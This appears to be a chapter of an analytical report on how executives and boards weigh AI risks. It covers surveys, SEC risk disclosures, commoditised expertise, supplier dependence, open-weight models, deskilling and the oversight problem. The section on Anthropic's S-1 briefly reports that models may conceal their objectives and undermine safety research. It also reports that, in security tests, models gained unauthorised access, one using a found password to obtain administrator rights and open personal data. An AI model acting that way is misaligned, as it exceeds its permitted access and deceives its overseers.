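*AI's Reality Check* (Groysberg and Abbott, 2026) reports a June 2025 survey of 240 executives, conducted with The Official Board, an online directory of company leaders. Groysberg and Abbott asked whether AI was a threat or an opportunity for the executive's organisation. Of the respondents, 87% called it an opportunity, 11% were neutral or mixed, and only 2%, or about five people, saw it purely as a threat. Groysberg and Abbott contrast this result with headlines about superintelligent AI wiping out humanity, but their question was too narrow to support that contrast. An executive who expects AI to raise profits for ten years, and fears for humanity after that, can truthfully call it an opportunity for the organisation.

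The consultancy BCG, which sells AI advice, asks about risks more directly. For its report *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (January 2026), 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives (CEOs), named the three AI risks that concerned them most. The 2025 figures are calculated from the changes BCG reports.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and cybersecurity | 65% | 53% |
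| Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions | 48% | 41% |
| Regulation and compliance | 44% | 39% |
| Technological failure | 32% | 38% |
| Geopolitical instability | 7% | 17% |
| Environmental impact of AI | 5% | 13% |

The 2026 figures add up to 201%. If everyone named three risks, the total would be 300%, so about a third of the choices went to risks that BCG's chart leaves out. Job losses could be among them, and could rank well above geopolitics.

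Lack of control, the risk on this list closest to a worry about highly capable AI, fell by seven points. Leaders don't necessarily feel more in control. The three falling risks lost 24 points in total and the three rising ones gained 24, so some executives may be as worried about control as before but now put geopolitics in their top three instead.

Companies expect to give AI more authority. In a 2025 survey of 2,102 people by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, 10% said AI had considerable decision-making authority in their organisation, and 35% expected this in three years.

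Directors gave similar answers in PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, published in September 2026, which covers about 600 directors of listed US companies. PwC also sells AI advice. The survey asked directors which AI risks most concerned them in overseeing the company and let them choose up to three. Of the 561 who answered, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, and 44% chose large investments without clear returns. The third most common choice, at 35%, was relying so much on AI that human judgement weakens, a long-term concern because the loss would probably build up over years.

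PwC's top category is so broad that directors worried only about stolen designs and directors worried only about hackers would both have chosen it. BCG's top category has the same problem to a lesser degree.

KPMG, another firm that sells AI advice, surveyed 400 CEOs of large US companies for its 2026 outlook. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 85% expected cybercrime and poor cybersecurity to affect their organisation's prosperity over the next three years. Fewer expected this of inflation, geopolitics or the pace of technological change. In the survey, 78% said they were spending more on security because of targeted attacks and deception that use AI, and 73% because of the data risks of their own AI agents.

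Tim Walsh, who heads KPMG in the US, told Lichtenberg that cyber defence is a "multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for the firm. BCG and PwC also sell security services, so all three have a reason to publicise this worry. Still, they asked different people different questions and got the same answer, so corporate leaders probably do rank it highly.

### Jobs, now and in five years

In November, Walsh said his talks with CEOs had moved on from job cuts. Revell (2026) reports in *Boardroom AI talks turn from job cuts to cyber threats* that the talks now centre on cyber risks and changing the business. A year earlier, interviewers would start by asking Walsh when he would halve KPMG's workforce.

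His firm's survey suggests that the subject has not gone away. Of the CEOs surveyed, 53% plan to reduce staff in some areas over the next two to five years because of AI, up from 35% a year before. Yet 89% expect their total headcount to grow over the next three years, mostly by less than 5%. A company can do both by employing fewer bookkeepers and more engineers, for example. Walsh advised treating the numbers as rough: "You've got to discount the percentages." The fear of mass layoffs may have faded, while plans for smaller cuts have spread.

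Leaders expect AI to have larger effects over longer periods. In early April 2026, Chief Executive Group, which runs AI events for executives, and the Long-Term Stock Exchange surveyed 109 CEOs and directors of US companies. Corporate Board Member's *CEO-Board Survey Finds Big Workforce Changes Ahead Due To AI* reports that 16% expected AI to reduce their total workforce within a year, 43% within three years and 53% within five. These figures do not necessarily contradict the KPMG survey, because these respondents were judging the effect of AI alone. A company could expect AI to cut 5% of its jobs and sales growth to add 7%.

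In the survey, only 33% of respondents from companies with strategies of six years or more expected AI to shrink the workforce within five years, against 55% of the rest. That result would suit the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which promotes long-term strategy, but the first group must have been tiny. An overall figure of 53% implies that it made up only about 9% of the sample ((55 − 53) ÷ (55 − 33)), or roughly ten people.

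The boldest expectation comes from BCG's January survey, in which about 60% of CEOs agreed that by 2030 AI will have eliminated or transformed more than half of the roles in their organisation, including those at the top. Because the statement combines elimination with transformation, someone who expects every accountant to keep a job and use new software could agree with it. Even so, most of these CEOs expect AI to change a great deal within four years.

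### Boards want to move faster than chief executives

BCG also surveyed 351 CEOs and 274 directors in March 2026, all from companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Of the respondents, 44% were in the US and about three-quarters came from private companies. In BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026), 61% of the CEOs agreed with the statement "My board is rushing AI transformation", and more than a third agreed that their board overestimates what AI can replace. Among the directors, 75% rated their knowledge of AI as equal to or better than their peers'.

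Leaders were blunter in their written comments. One CEO wanted the board to stop following "fake business news" about what AI can do. A director wanted the CEO to "dream for the future" and be ready to change the whole business model.

BCG suggests that directors who know little about AI push for speed because they are afraid of missing out. The evidence for this is weak, because only 2% of the directors, or about five people, said they were uncertain of their knowledge. BCG's chart splits that group's views on pace 40%, 20% and 40%, which would match two, one and two people giving each answer.

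A simpler explanation is that boards and CEOs see different evidence. A director who reads that AI has reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad may wonder why the company still employs people to check invoices, while the CEO has watched AI fail to find the right invoice. Both are right about part of the technology, and they would disagree less if they discussed particular tasks. Similarly, in the Chief Executive Group survey, directors more often named a lack of strategic clarity as a barrier, while CEOs more often named practical problems such as cultural resistance and slow decisions.

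CEOs also feel pressure to show results soon. They believe 35% of their performance review depends on returns from AI, though directors put it at 27%. In BCG's January survey, half of the CEOs thought their job security depended on getting AI right by the end of 2026, which gives them little reason to spend money on a problem that may arrive in 2031.

This disagreement is about how fast to adopt AI that already exists or soon will. A board can push for speed because it expects AI to surpass the staff soon or because a competitor has announced something, and BCG's questions don't distinguish between these reasons.

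### What companies disclose by law

Every company listed in the United States files a yearly report, the 10-K, with a "risk factors" section that describes the most significant risks to the company or its shares. If the section is false or incomplete, the regulator can penalise the company and shareholders can sue, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues explain in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), and executives can face criminal charges.

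Companies disclose risk factors to tell investors what makes the shares risky and to protect themselves against lawsuits, according to *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (Ervine, 2026). The second purpose leads them to disclose too much. Suppose a paragraph about a remote risk costs $2,000 in legal fees, and leaving it out creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lawsuit costing $10 million. The expected cost of leaving it out is $10,000, so the company adds the paragraph even though it thinks the event will almost certainly never happen. A long list of risks is therefore weak evidence that managers are worried.

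Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these reports from 2020 to 2024 and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% to 43%. Of all companies, 26% mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. The mentions averaged only 2.7 sentences per company, though, and much of the wording was vague enough to fit any firm.

The researchers then read the disclosures of 50 companies closely, including the ten largest technology firms. Legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new rules, took up the most space, followed by competitive risks, such as falling behind rivals. None of the companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, people losing their jobs to AI or AI's harm to the environment.

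The surveys suggest that these companies do think about AI's effects on the environment and jobs. Thirteen percent of the executives in BCG's January survey named AI's environmental impact among their top three risks, and many leaders expect AI to reduce their workforce. The law covers harm to the company and its investors, who may well profit when AI replaces staff. The reports also cover 2024, when AI was far less capable, so more recent ones may include more about its capabilities.

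### What AI developers tell investors

AI companies have to describe the risks of AI in more detail when they sell shares, because AI is their product. Before a company first offers shares to the public in the US, it files a prospectus on a form called an S-1, which also has a section on risk factors.

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The length is less remarkable than it looks. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, needed 50,400 words, and the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. The content is more unusual:

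- Anthropic warns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, in a passage quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).
- Its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including research on safety. A model that doesn't share the company's goals could undermine that work, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports.
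- Models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.
- Flaws could pass from one model to the next and add up, and the company might notice a sharp acceleration in AI development only afterwards. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes both warnings.
- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

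Some of the risks have already occurred on a small scale. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

Critics think Anthropic understates the danger, despite the alarmed headlines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, as a concern that people have raised. Meanwhile, the company's core plan is to have AI develop better AI, and it tells investors that rivals will beat it otherwise. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, and the wording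 of the S-1 is mild by comparison. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document offers little to people who will never own a share. Because a prospectus exists to inform investors, he proposes a second one for the public.

The warnings are probably sincere, since Anthropic's leaders have said similar things for years. But those public statements also made it legally risky to omit the subject. Warning that a product may become too powerful to control also implies that it will be very powerful, which investors may like. In the same document, Anthropic predicts that AI will transform the economy more than electricity or industrialisation did.

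SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed its own prospectus in May. Its risk factors, which cover rockets and satellites as well as AI, take up 38 pages, according to the table of contents in the *S-1* (2026). The AI risks that journalists picked out are much more immediate than Anthropic's. SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, as Satter, Wang and Dastin report. It also listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as risks, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. An earlier draft warned that AI data centres in space might never pay off, as Wang (2026) reports.

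OpenAI's warnings aren't public because the company submitted its S-1 confidentially in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September it ruled out selling shares in 2026 and gave safety as a reason (The National, 2026, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*). By then Amodei had called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had backed him. So the people who build the most capable AI treat it as a serious long-term concern, at least in public, but the leaders of the companies that buy it rarely mention that concern.

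### Neglect or sensible priorities?

Leaders outside the AI industry may be neglecting the long term because it seems remote or too much like science fiction, or they may have considered it and decided to deal first with what they can change. A retailer can buy better protection against hackers but can do little about the pace of AI research. Short-term and long-term concerns also partly overlap. A company that limits what its AI agents can access today will be better prepared for more capable ones, and a CEO who fears AI-written malware is already worried about AI that outperforms the company's own security staff.

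Surveys limited to the top three risks can't show which explanation is right. Two CEOs could both name cybersecurity, regulation and technological failure, even if one would have ranked AI that surpasses the staff fourth and the other had never thought about it.

Quantum computers offer a useful comparison because they pose a future risk that companies can act on now. They may eventually break the encryption that protects most data, and replacements for it exist. In KPMG's survey, 62% of the CEOs knew about the risk but didn't treat it as a priority, and only 4% had a plan, although US executive orders require a switch to new encryption by 2030 or 2031. The 4% probably understates how prepared companies are, because 34% said the threat was behind some of their security spending.

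Retraining is another area where companies could act. In the April survey, 53% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within five years. 60% said their AI investment was going to software and tools, but only 27% said it was going to retraining staff. Companies may be neglecting retraining, or some may have decided to let people go and see no point in retraining them.

On this evidence, sensible priorities are a fairly good explanation for why a retailer doesn't list human extinction among its risks, but a weaker one for why companies put off things they could do themselves. A third possibility is that leaders have considered the forecasts and don't believe them.

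A better survey would describe a specific event, such as AI outperforming a company's best people in its main business by 2031. It would ask separately how likely this is, how much it would matter, whether the company could do anything useful now, and whether it has.

| Does the leader think the event is likely and important? | Could the company do something useful now? | Has it done so? | Best explanation |
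|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Sensible priorities |
| Yes | Yes | No | Neglect, unless other measures are more urgent |
| No, after looking at the evidence | Yes or no | No | Disagreement with the forecasts |
| Has never considered it | Unknown | No | Neglect |

Answers to such questions would still only show what leaders say, and people like to appear far-sighted. Board minutes and budgets would be harder to fake. The most informative entries would be low-cost measures that are useful mainly if AI surpasses the company's staff, such as a contract that lets the company change AI suppliers at short notice. A company that has considered such measures and rejected them for a stated reason isn't neglecting the future, even if its decision turns out to be wrong.

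The next round of surveys could also help, because BCG's January survey and the two from the spring came before AI's most famous results in mathematics. If leaders' concern about control doesn't rise after those results, neglect or disbelief becomes a more likely explanation. To test this, BCG would have to let leaders rate every risk separately, so that a new worry about geopolitics can't displace an older one from the list.

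## Competition, dependence on suppliers and the loss of skills

AI that does expert work well could harm an organisation even if it never malfunctions. Competitors could buy the same expertise, the AI's supplier could raise the price or withdraw access, and staff could stop learning skills that the organisation still needs. For a consultancy or a law firm, AI about as good as its own staff would be enough to cause these problems, even if it were not better than everyone at everything.

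### When anyone can buy expertise

Many firms sell expert work that their customers can't do well themselves. They can charge a lot because experts are scarce and take years to train, so a competitor can't add a hundred of them within a month. With good enough AI, a competitor could add nearly as much capacity in that time. The price of the work would then fall towards the cost of running the AI and checking its output.

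Suppose a consultancy sells studies that help manufacturers decide whether to enter a foreign market. Each study takes 160 hours at $150 an hour, so it costs $24,000 to produce. The consultancy charges $40,000 and keeps $16,000. Suppose an AI can then produce a study of the same quality for $500, plus 20 hours of checking by a senior consultant at $200 an hour, for a total of $4,500.

As long as no rival has the AI, the consultancy can go on charging $40,000 for the study and keep $35,500 of it. But the AI's developer will sell to anyone. One rival offers the study for $30,000, another for $15,000, and the price eventually settles at, say, $5,400. That leaves the consultancy $900 of profit and gives customers nearly all of the saving.

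Rivals could also come from outside consulting. A manufacturer could have its own sales staff run the AI, or a handful of people could start a firm with almost no payroll. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the panel introduced earlier gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each have reported a value of $10 billion or more. The median superforecaster gave the same chance for the end of 2033.

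If expertise becomes plentiful, whatever stays scarce gains in relative value. A consultancy may have confidential records of what 300 earlier clients paid for land, permits and staff, which a rival with the same AI can't get. A bank has its licence, a port operator has its quay, and a family doctor has patients who trust her. Some of these advantages are safer than others. Customers who stayed with a firm for its good experts may leave once its rivals can offer equally good expertise, and a licence protects a bank only as long as the law limits who can do its business.

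AI can also make experts more valuable, depending on which part of the work it takes over. In their evidence review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain that technology can raise specialists' wages when it handles the less expert tasks and so increases demand for specialists, and can lower wages when it makes expert skills available to many more people. For example, an AI that finds the right version of a contract and the relevant emails leaves the lawyer more time for difficult clauses, but if AI lets a purchasing manager review the contract alone, the company has no reason to pay a lawyer to do it.

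#### The software sell-off of 2026

Investors had a sudden fright about this early in 2026. On Friday 30 January Anthropic released add-ons for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, that automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) describes what happened to some of the companies that sell information and services to professionals on the following Tuesday:

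| Company | Business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal database Westlaw, and Reuters itself | Nearly 18% during the day |
| RELX | Legal and scientific information | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and tax information | About 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |

Analysts gave two different reasons. Those at Morgan Stanley said that investors expected specialised AI tools to take legal business from Thomson Reuters. An analyst at the investment firm Schroders added that AI lets companies manage with fewer staff, which hurts suppliers that charge for software per user. A software company could therefore lose revenue because its customers employ fewer people, even if no AI competes with its product.

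Thomson Reuters' tools for automating lawyers' routine steps were in more danger than its large legal database, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. That fits the idea that data hold their value better than know-how. However, the company had made the tools a major focus for growth.

The fall continued until April, by which time the S&P 500 index of software and services companies had lost more than 26% since late January. Traders called it the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's name for programs that customers rent. The index then recovered, and Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reports that on 6 October it stood at its highest since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's earnings growth for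 2026 from 13.8% to 20.6%, and several cybersecurity companies had more than doubled in value as customers spent more on protection. In August, Henriques (2026) had already called the sell-off a misguided panic in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*.

The investors who sold in February were wrong about 2026, but they may still be right about later years. A share price depends on profits far into the future, and one good year is weak evidence about those. The index also covers only American companies, so its recovery doesn't show how RELX or Wolters Kluwer fared. RELX's underlying revenue still rose 7% in the first nine months of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook* (2026). Accenture, which sells its consultants' time, is probably the company most like the invented consultancy, and Jose lists it among those with strong earnings. One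 strategist told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres might make AI programming a bigger threat to software firms.

#### Would customers buy more?

Optimists reply that cheap expertise will attract many new buyers. A manufacturer that used to order one $40,000 study might order several at $5,400, and small firms that never hired a consultant might start. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that employment can rise after automation if lower prices lead customers to buy much more. The effect on the consulting industry depends on how much more its clients buy.

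| Studies sold for each one sold before | Customers' spending | Hours of human work | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before AI) | $40,000 | 160 | $16,000 |
| 3 | $16,200 | 60 | $2,700 |
| 8 | $43,200 | 160 | $7,200 |
| 20 | $108,000 | 400 | $18,000 |

If sales grow eightfold, the industry needs as many hours of work as before and takes in slightly more money, but it makes less than half the profit. Profit recovers only when sales have grown about 18-fold. So even if the optimists are right, customers and perhaps staff would benefit more than the firm's owners.

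In practice, the extra demand hasn't always appeared. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand in online freelance markets fell by 20% to 50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. People may well be producing more text and translations than before, but they make much of it themselves with AI instead of paying a freelancer. In radiology, as described earlier, demand rose.

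A firm would probably see the first signs of this in its routine products. Some customers would ask for discounts because "AI does most of it now", and others would stop ordering and do the work themselves. Unfamiliar bidders would win contracts at a fraction of the usual price. Revenue is a poor warning sign because, in the example, it can hold up while most of the profit disappears.

### Depending on a few suppliers

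Once the consultancy produces its studies with AI, it can't go back to the old method, because its analysts have left and nobody will pay $40,000 for a study any more. It charges $5,400 for a study and pays $500 of that to the AI's supplier. If the supplier triples its price, a study costs $5,500 to produce and the consultancy loses $100 on each. If its rivals use the same supplier, they will all have to charge more, and customers will bear the increase. If its rivals use a cheaper supplier, the consultancy has to switch quickly.

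Organisations have few suppliers to choose from. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers and which customers can use only over the internet. Prices seem unlikely to rise for work that AI already does well, because the cost of a given level of quality has been falling fast. The risk is greater for a firm whose customers expect the best available model, since it has to pay whatever that model costs.

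Suppliers can also become competitors. Anthropic sells its models to software companies, and its January add-ons took it into some of its customers' markets. Three weeks after the worst day of the sell-off, it announced connections between Claude and the products of several companies that its agent threatened, including FactSet. When a supplier is both a partner and a rival, it is hard for a customer to decide how much to reveal about its business.

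#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier's dispute with a government can also cause its customers to lose access to its products. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Department of War (the Pentagon), ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides couldn't agree, and the dispute went to two courts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) is the source for most of the dates.

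| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a significant supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the decision |
| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside a separate designation under another law |
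| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The government's first measures went far beyond military work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the president and Hegseth told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, including non-military business. The court called the record behind these actions "slim". The narrower label that survived in Washington keeps contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to an April description by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

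The two courts reached different results because they applied different laws. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the Californian ruling, but the 2018 law in its own case defines supply-chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it denies the buyer some function. Anthropic argued that it has no remote off switch for Claude. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't keep using an old version forever. The majority also held that good intentions make no difference.

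Judge Henderson disagreed, arguing that the law is about hostile and deceptive acts, such as sabotage, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would also have to choose between accepting the government's demands and being labelled a threat to national security. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to predict from, and the exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

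A defence contractor that had built its work around Claude had no part in this dispute and could not settle it. It also could not safely wait for the appeals court's ruling, which came more than three weeks after the 180 days ran out on 2 September. The majority's reasoning could also apply to other developers, because they all retrain their models and decide what those models will refuse to do. A government would still have to want another designation, so the risk is greatest for companies that sell to governments.

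#### Open-weight models as a fallback

A company worried about depending on a supplier can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on computers they choose. The developer can't raise the price of a downloaded copy or switch it off. Open-weight models used to be much worse than the best closed ones, and it is unclear how far behind they are now.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He counts the days since a closed model on public sale first reached the open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the model in November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight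 model, so any single figure depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months on the ECI since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a gap of 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. Mozilla campaigns for open software and would like the gap to be small, but its figure is larger than Raschka's.

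The gap is wider in some cases that matter to companies. A firm whose customers won't accept a Chinese model would have to use an American one, and the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two papers use different tests, so the difference between their figures doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since.

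If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest figures suggest, an open model that is 93 days behind the best closed model can manage tasks only about 55% as long. Mozilla's own calculation gives nearly the same ratio. Whether this matters depends on the work. If a closed model was good enough at reviewing a company's contracts in August, an open one probably is by December, and the company could switch without its customers noticing. But a security team defending against attackers who use the newest models is much worse off with a model that is three months behind. Interconnects argues against relying on open models because the best closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so the open ones never quite catch up.

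Switching also takes work. The company has to rent or buy the hardware, connect the model to its files and test it on its own tasks, because an untested fallback is unreliable. Open weights don't remove all legal risk either. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on them in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A downloaded model would keep running after a ban, but a company might no longer be allowed to use it.

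Open-weight models reduce firms' dependence on suppliers but increase competition. If anyone can download something close to last quarter's best model, an exclusive deal with a leading developer won't protect a firm for long. The consultancy might keep its $35,500 a study for only three or four months.

A growing gap would be the clearest sign that dependence is becoming dangerous, especially if it passed a year or if developers stopped publishing their strong models. Other warning signs would be a supplier offering its best model only to selected buyers, giving less notice before retiring old models, or starting to advertise to its customers' own clients.

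### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The third most common worry among the directors PwC surveyed was that over-reliance on AI would weaken human judgement. An experienced doctor who gets used to AI may become worse at working without it, and a trainee who has always had AI may never learn to work well without it. The experienced doctor's decline could show within months, and practice would probably reverse it. But a shortage of new experts shows only when the old ones retire, and by then it takes years to fix.

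#### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

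That is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than lost skill could explain the decline, though. The study compares two periods, and the patients or the working conditions may have changed between them. It covers 795 examinations from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. The AI presumably didn't make them worse while they were using it, so this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time.

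The study is a reason to take the loss of skill seriously, but little more than that. A better study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI on the same kind of patients.

#### Fewer beginners

Most experts learn what a good result looks like by first doing simple work, such as checking references, preparing first drafts and writing small programs. AI is already good at much of this work, so a firm may see little reason to hire beginners for it.

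The damage from hiring fewer juniors takes a long time to appear. Suppose a law firm has 100 senior lawyers and five of them leave each year. It hires ten juniors a year, and half of them stay for the eight years it takes to become senior, so the number of senior lawyers stays at 100. Then the firm gives the juniors' work to AI and hires only four a year. For eight years the number of senior lawyers doesn't change, and the firm saves six salaries for every year's intake. After that, two juniors become senior each year while five seniors leave. Even if the firm notices at once and goes back to hiring ten, the new juniors take eight years to become senior, and by then the firm has only 76 senior lawyers.

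One firm can avoid this by hiring experienced people from its competitors. Firms can't all do that, but each has a reason to let the others pay for the training.

The main evidence that this has begun is the 13% relative fall in young Americans' employment in exposed occupations, mentioned earlier. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated it from the records of ADP, a large payroll company, after adjusting for anything that affected all of an employer's staff alike. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the 13% as a cut in junior hiring by companies that adopted AI. The payroll data don't support that claim, because the payroll study compared occupations and didn't observe which employers used AI.

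Criticism of such studies centres on this difference. An "exposed" occupation is one whose tasks AI could do, whether or not anybody uses it for them. Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effect on work, warns that these measures are noisy stand-ins for real use, and that cause and effect can run in both directions, since a firm short of workers may adopt AI for that reason. Other possible causes include the steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' unusually heavy hiring during the pandemic. The adjustment for employers wouldn't remove the effect of either if it hit junior programmers harder than their colleagues.

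Denmark is the main counterexample. The review puts AI's effects there at less than 1%, and Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study also found no link to AI adoption. All these studies use data from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show what much more capable models have done to junior jobs since.

The expert panel expects large technology companies to keep hiring few beginners. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. That share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, but had since fallen to 7%. The median expert expected it to stay close to 7% until 2040, while the median superforecaster expected 10% by then.

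A low share doesn't always mean few beginners. A company that hires 10,000 people, 15% of them beginners, takes on 1,500 beginners. If it hires 20,000 people, it takes on almost as many (1,400) at 7%. Large technology companies are also the employers best able to attract experienced staff from other employers, so their figures may be a poor guide to hiring at hospitals or law firms. Panellists didn't agree that AI was the cause. Some thought companies would combine AI with outside contractors and mid-level staff, while others pointed to the wider economy.

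The forecast also did not assume very capable AI. Most panellists were underestimating AI's progress in programming at the time, and they might have forecast even fewer beginners if they had been better informed.

#### Could AI train people instead?

AI might also help beginners become skilled sooner. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that AI raised productivity by 20% to 60% in controlled experiments, and that the least experienced people usually gained most on simple tasks. A trainee who can use an AI tutor all day might, for example, become an expert in five years instead of eight.

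But the same review warns that some of these gains may come from "passive pasting", where people hand in the AI's answer unchanged, so their work improves but they learn nothing. An employer who sees only the finished work can't tell whether the person has become more skilled. People also gained more from AI when they knew the project well and judged their own abilities accurately, and they mostly learn to do both by doing the work.

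Some lost skills don't matter. Few offices need anyone who can add long columns of figures by hand, because calculators hardly ever fail and are easy to check. A skill is worth keeping if the organisation would need it during an outage or a dispute with a supplier, or needs it to check the AI's work. For the law firm, recognising a dangerous clause is such a skill.

Firms could also change what beginners do, for instance by letting them meet clients in their first month and criticise the AI's drafts. Nobody knows yet whether this produces experts. The law firm can find out without waiting eight years by giving its second-year lawyers a contract to review without AI and comparing their work with that of earlier intakes at the same stage. If they do clearly worse, the firm still has time to change their training. It would also notice the shortage when recruiting, because lawyers with five or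 six years' experience would become harder to find and more expensive to hire.

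## Checking and securing systems that outperform the staff

When a junior lawyer drafts a contract, a more experienced one reads it before it goes out. This kind of review stops working once AI is better than everyone in the firm, and a shrinking supply of experts makes review harder still. Managers then have to decide whether to act on a result that none of their staff could have produced and perhaps none can judge. AI researchers call this the oversight problem. How bad it is depends mostly on whether work that is hard to do is also hard to check.

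### Hard to do but easy to check

AI's work is easiest to check in mathematics. According to the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use the proof assistant Lean, about 45% of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers of those papers don't have to trust the AI or even follow its reasoning, because they can run the code. Lean's creator explains in a talk (de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*) that a small core program decides whether a proof is valid, and that other programs can check the same proof independently. The part that people have to trust therefore stays small, however large and obscure the AI is.

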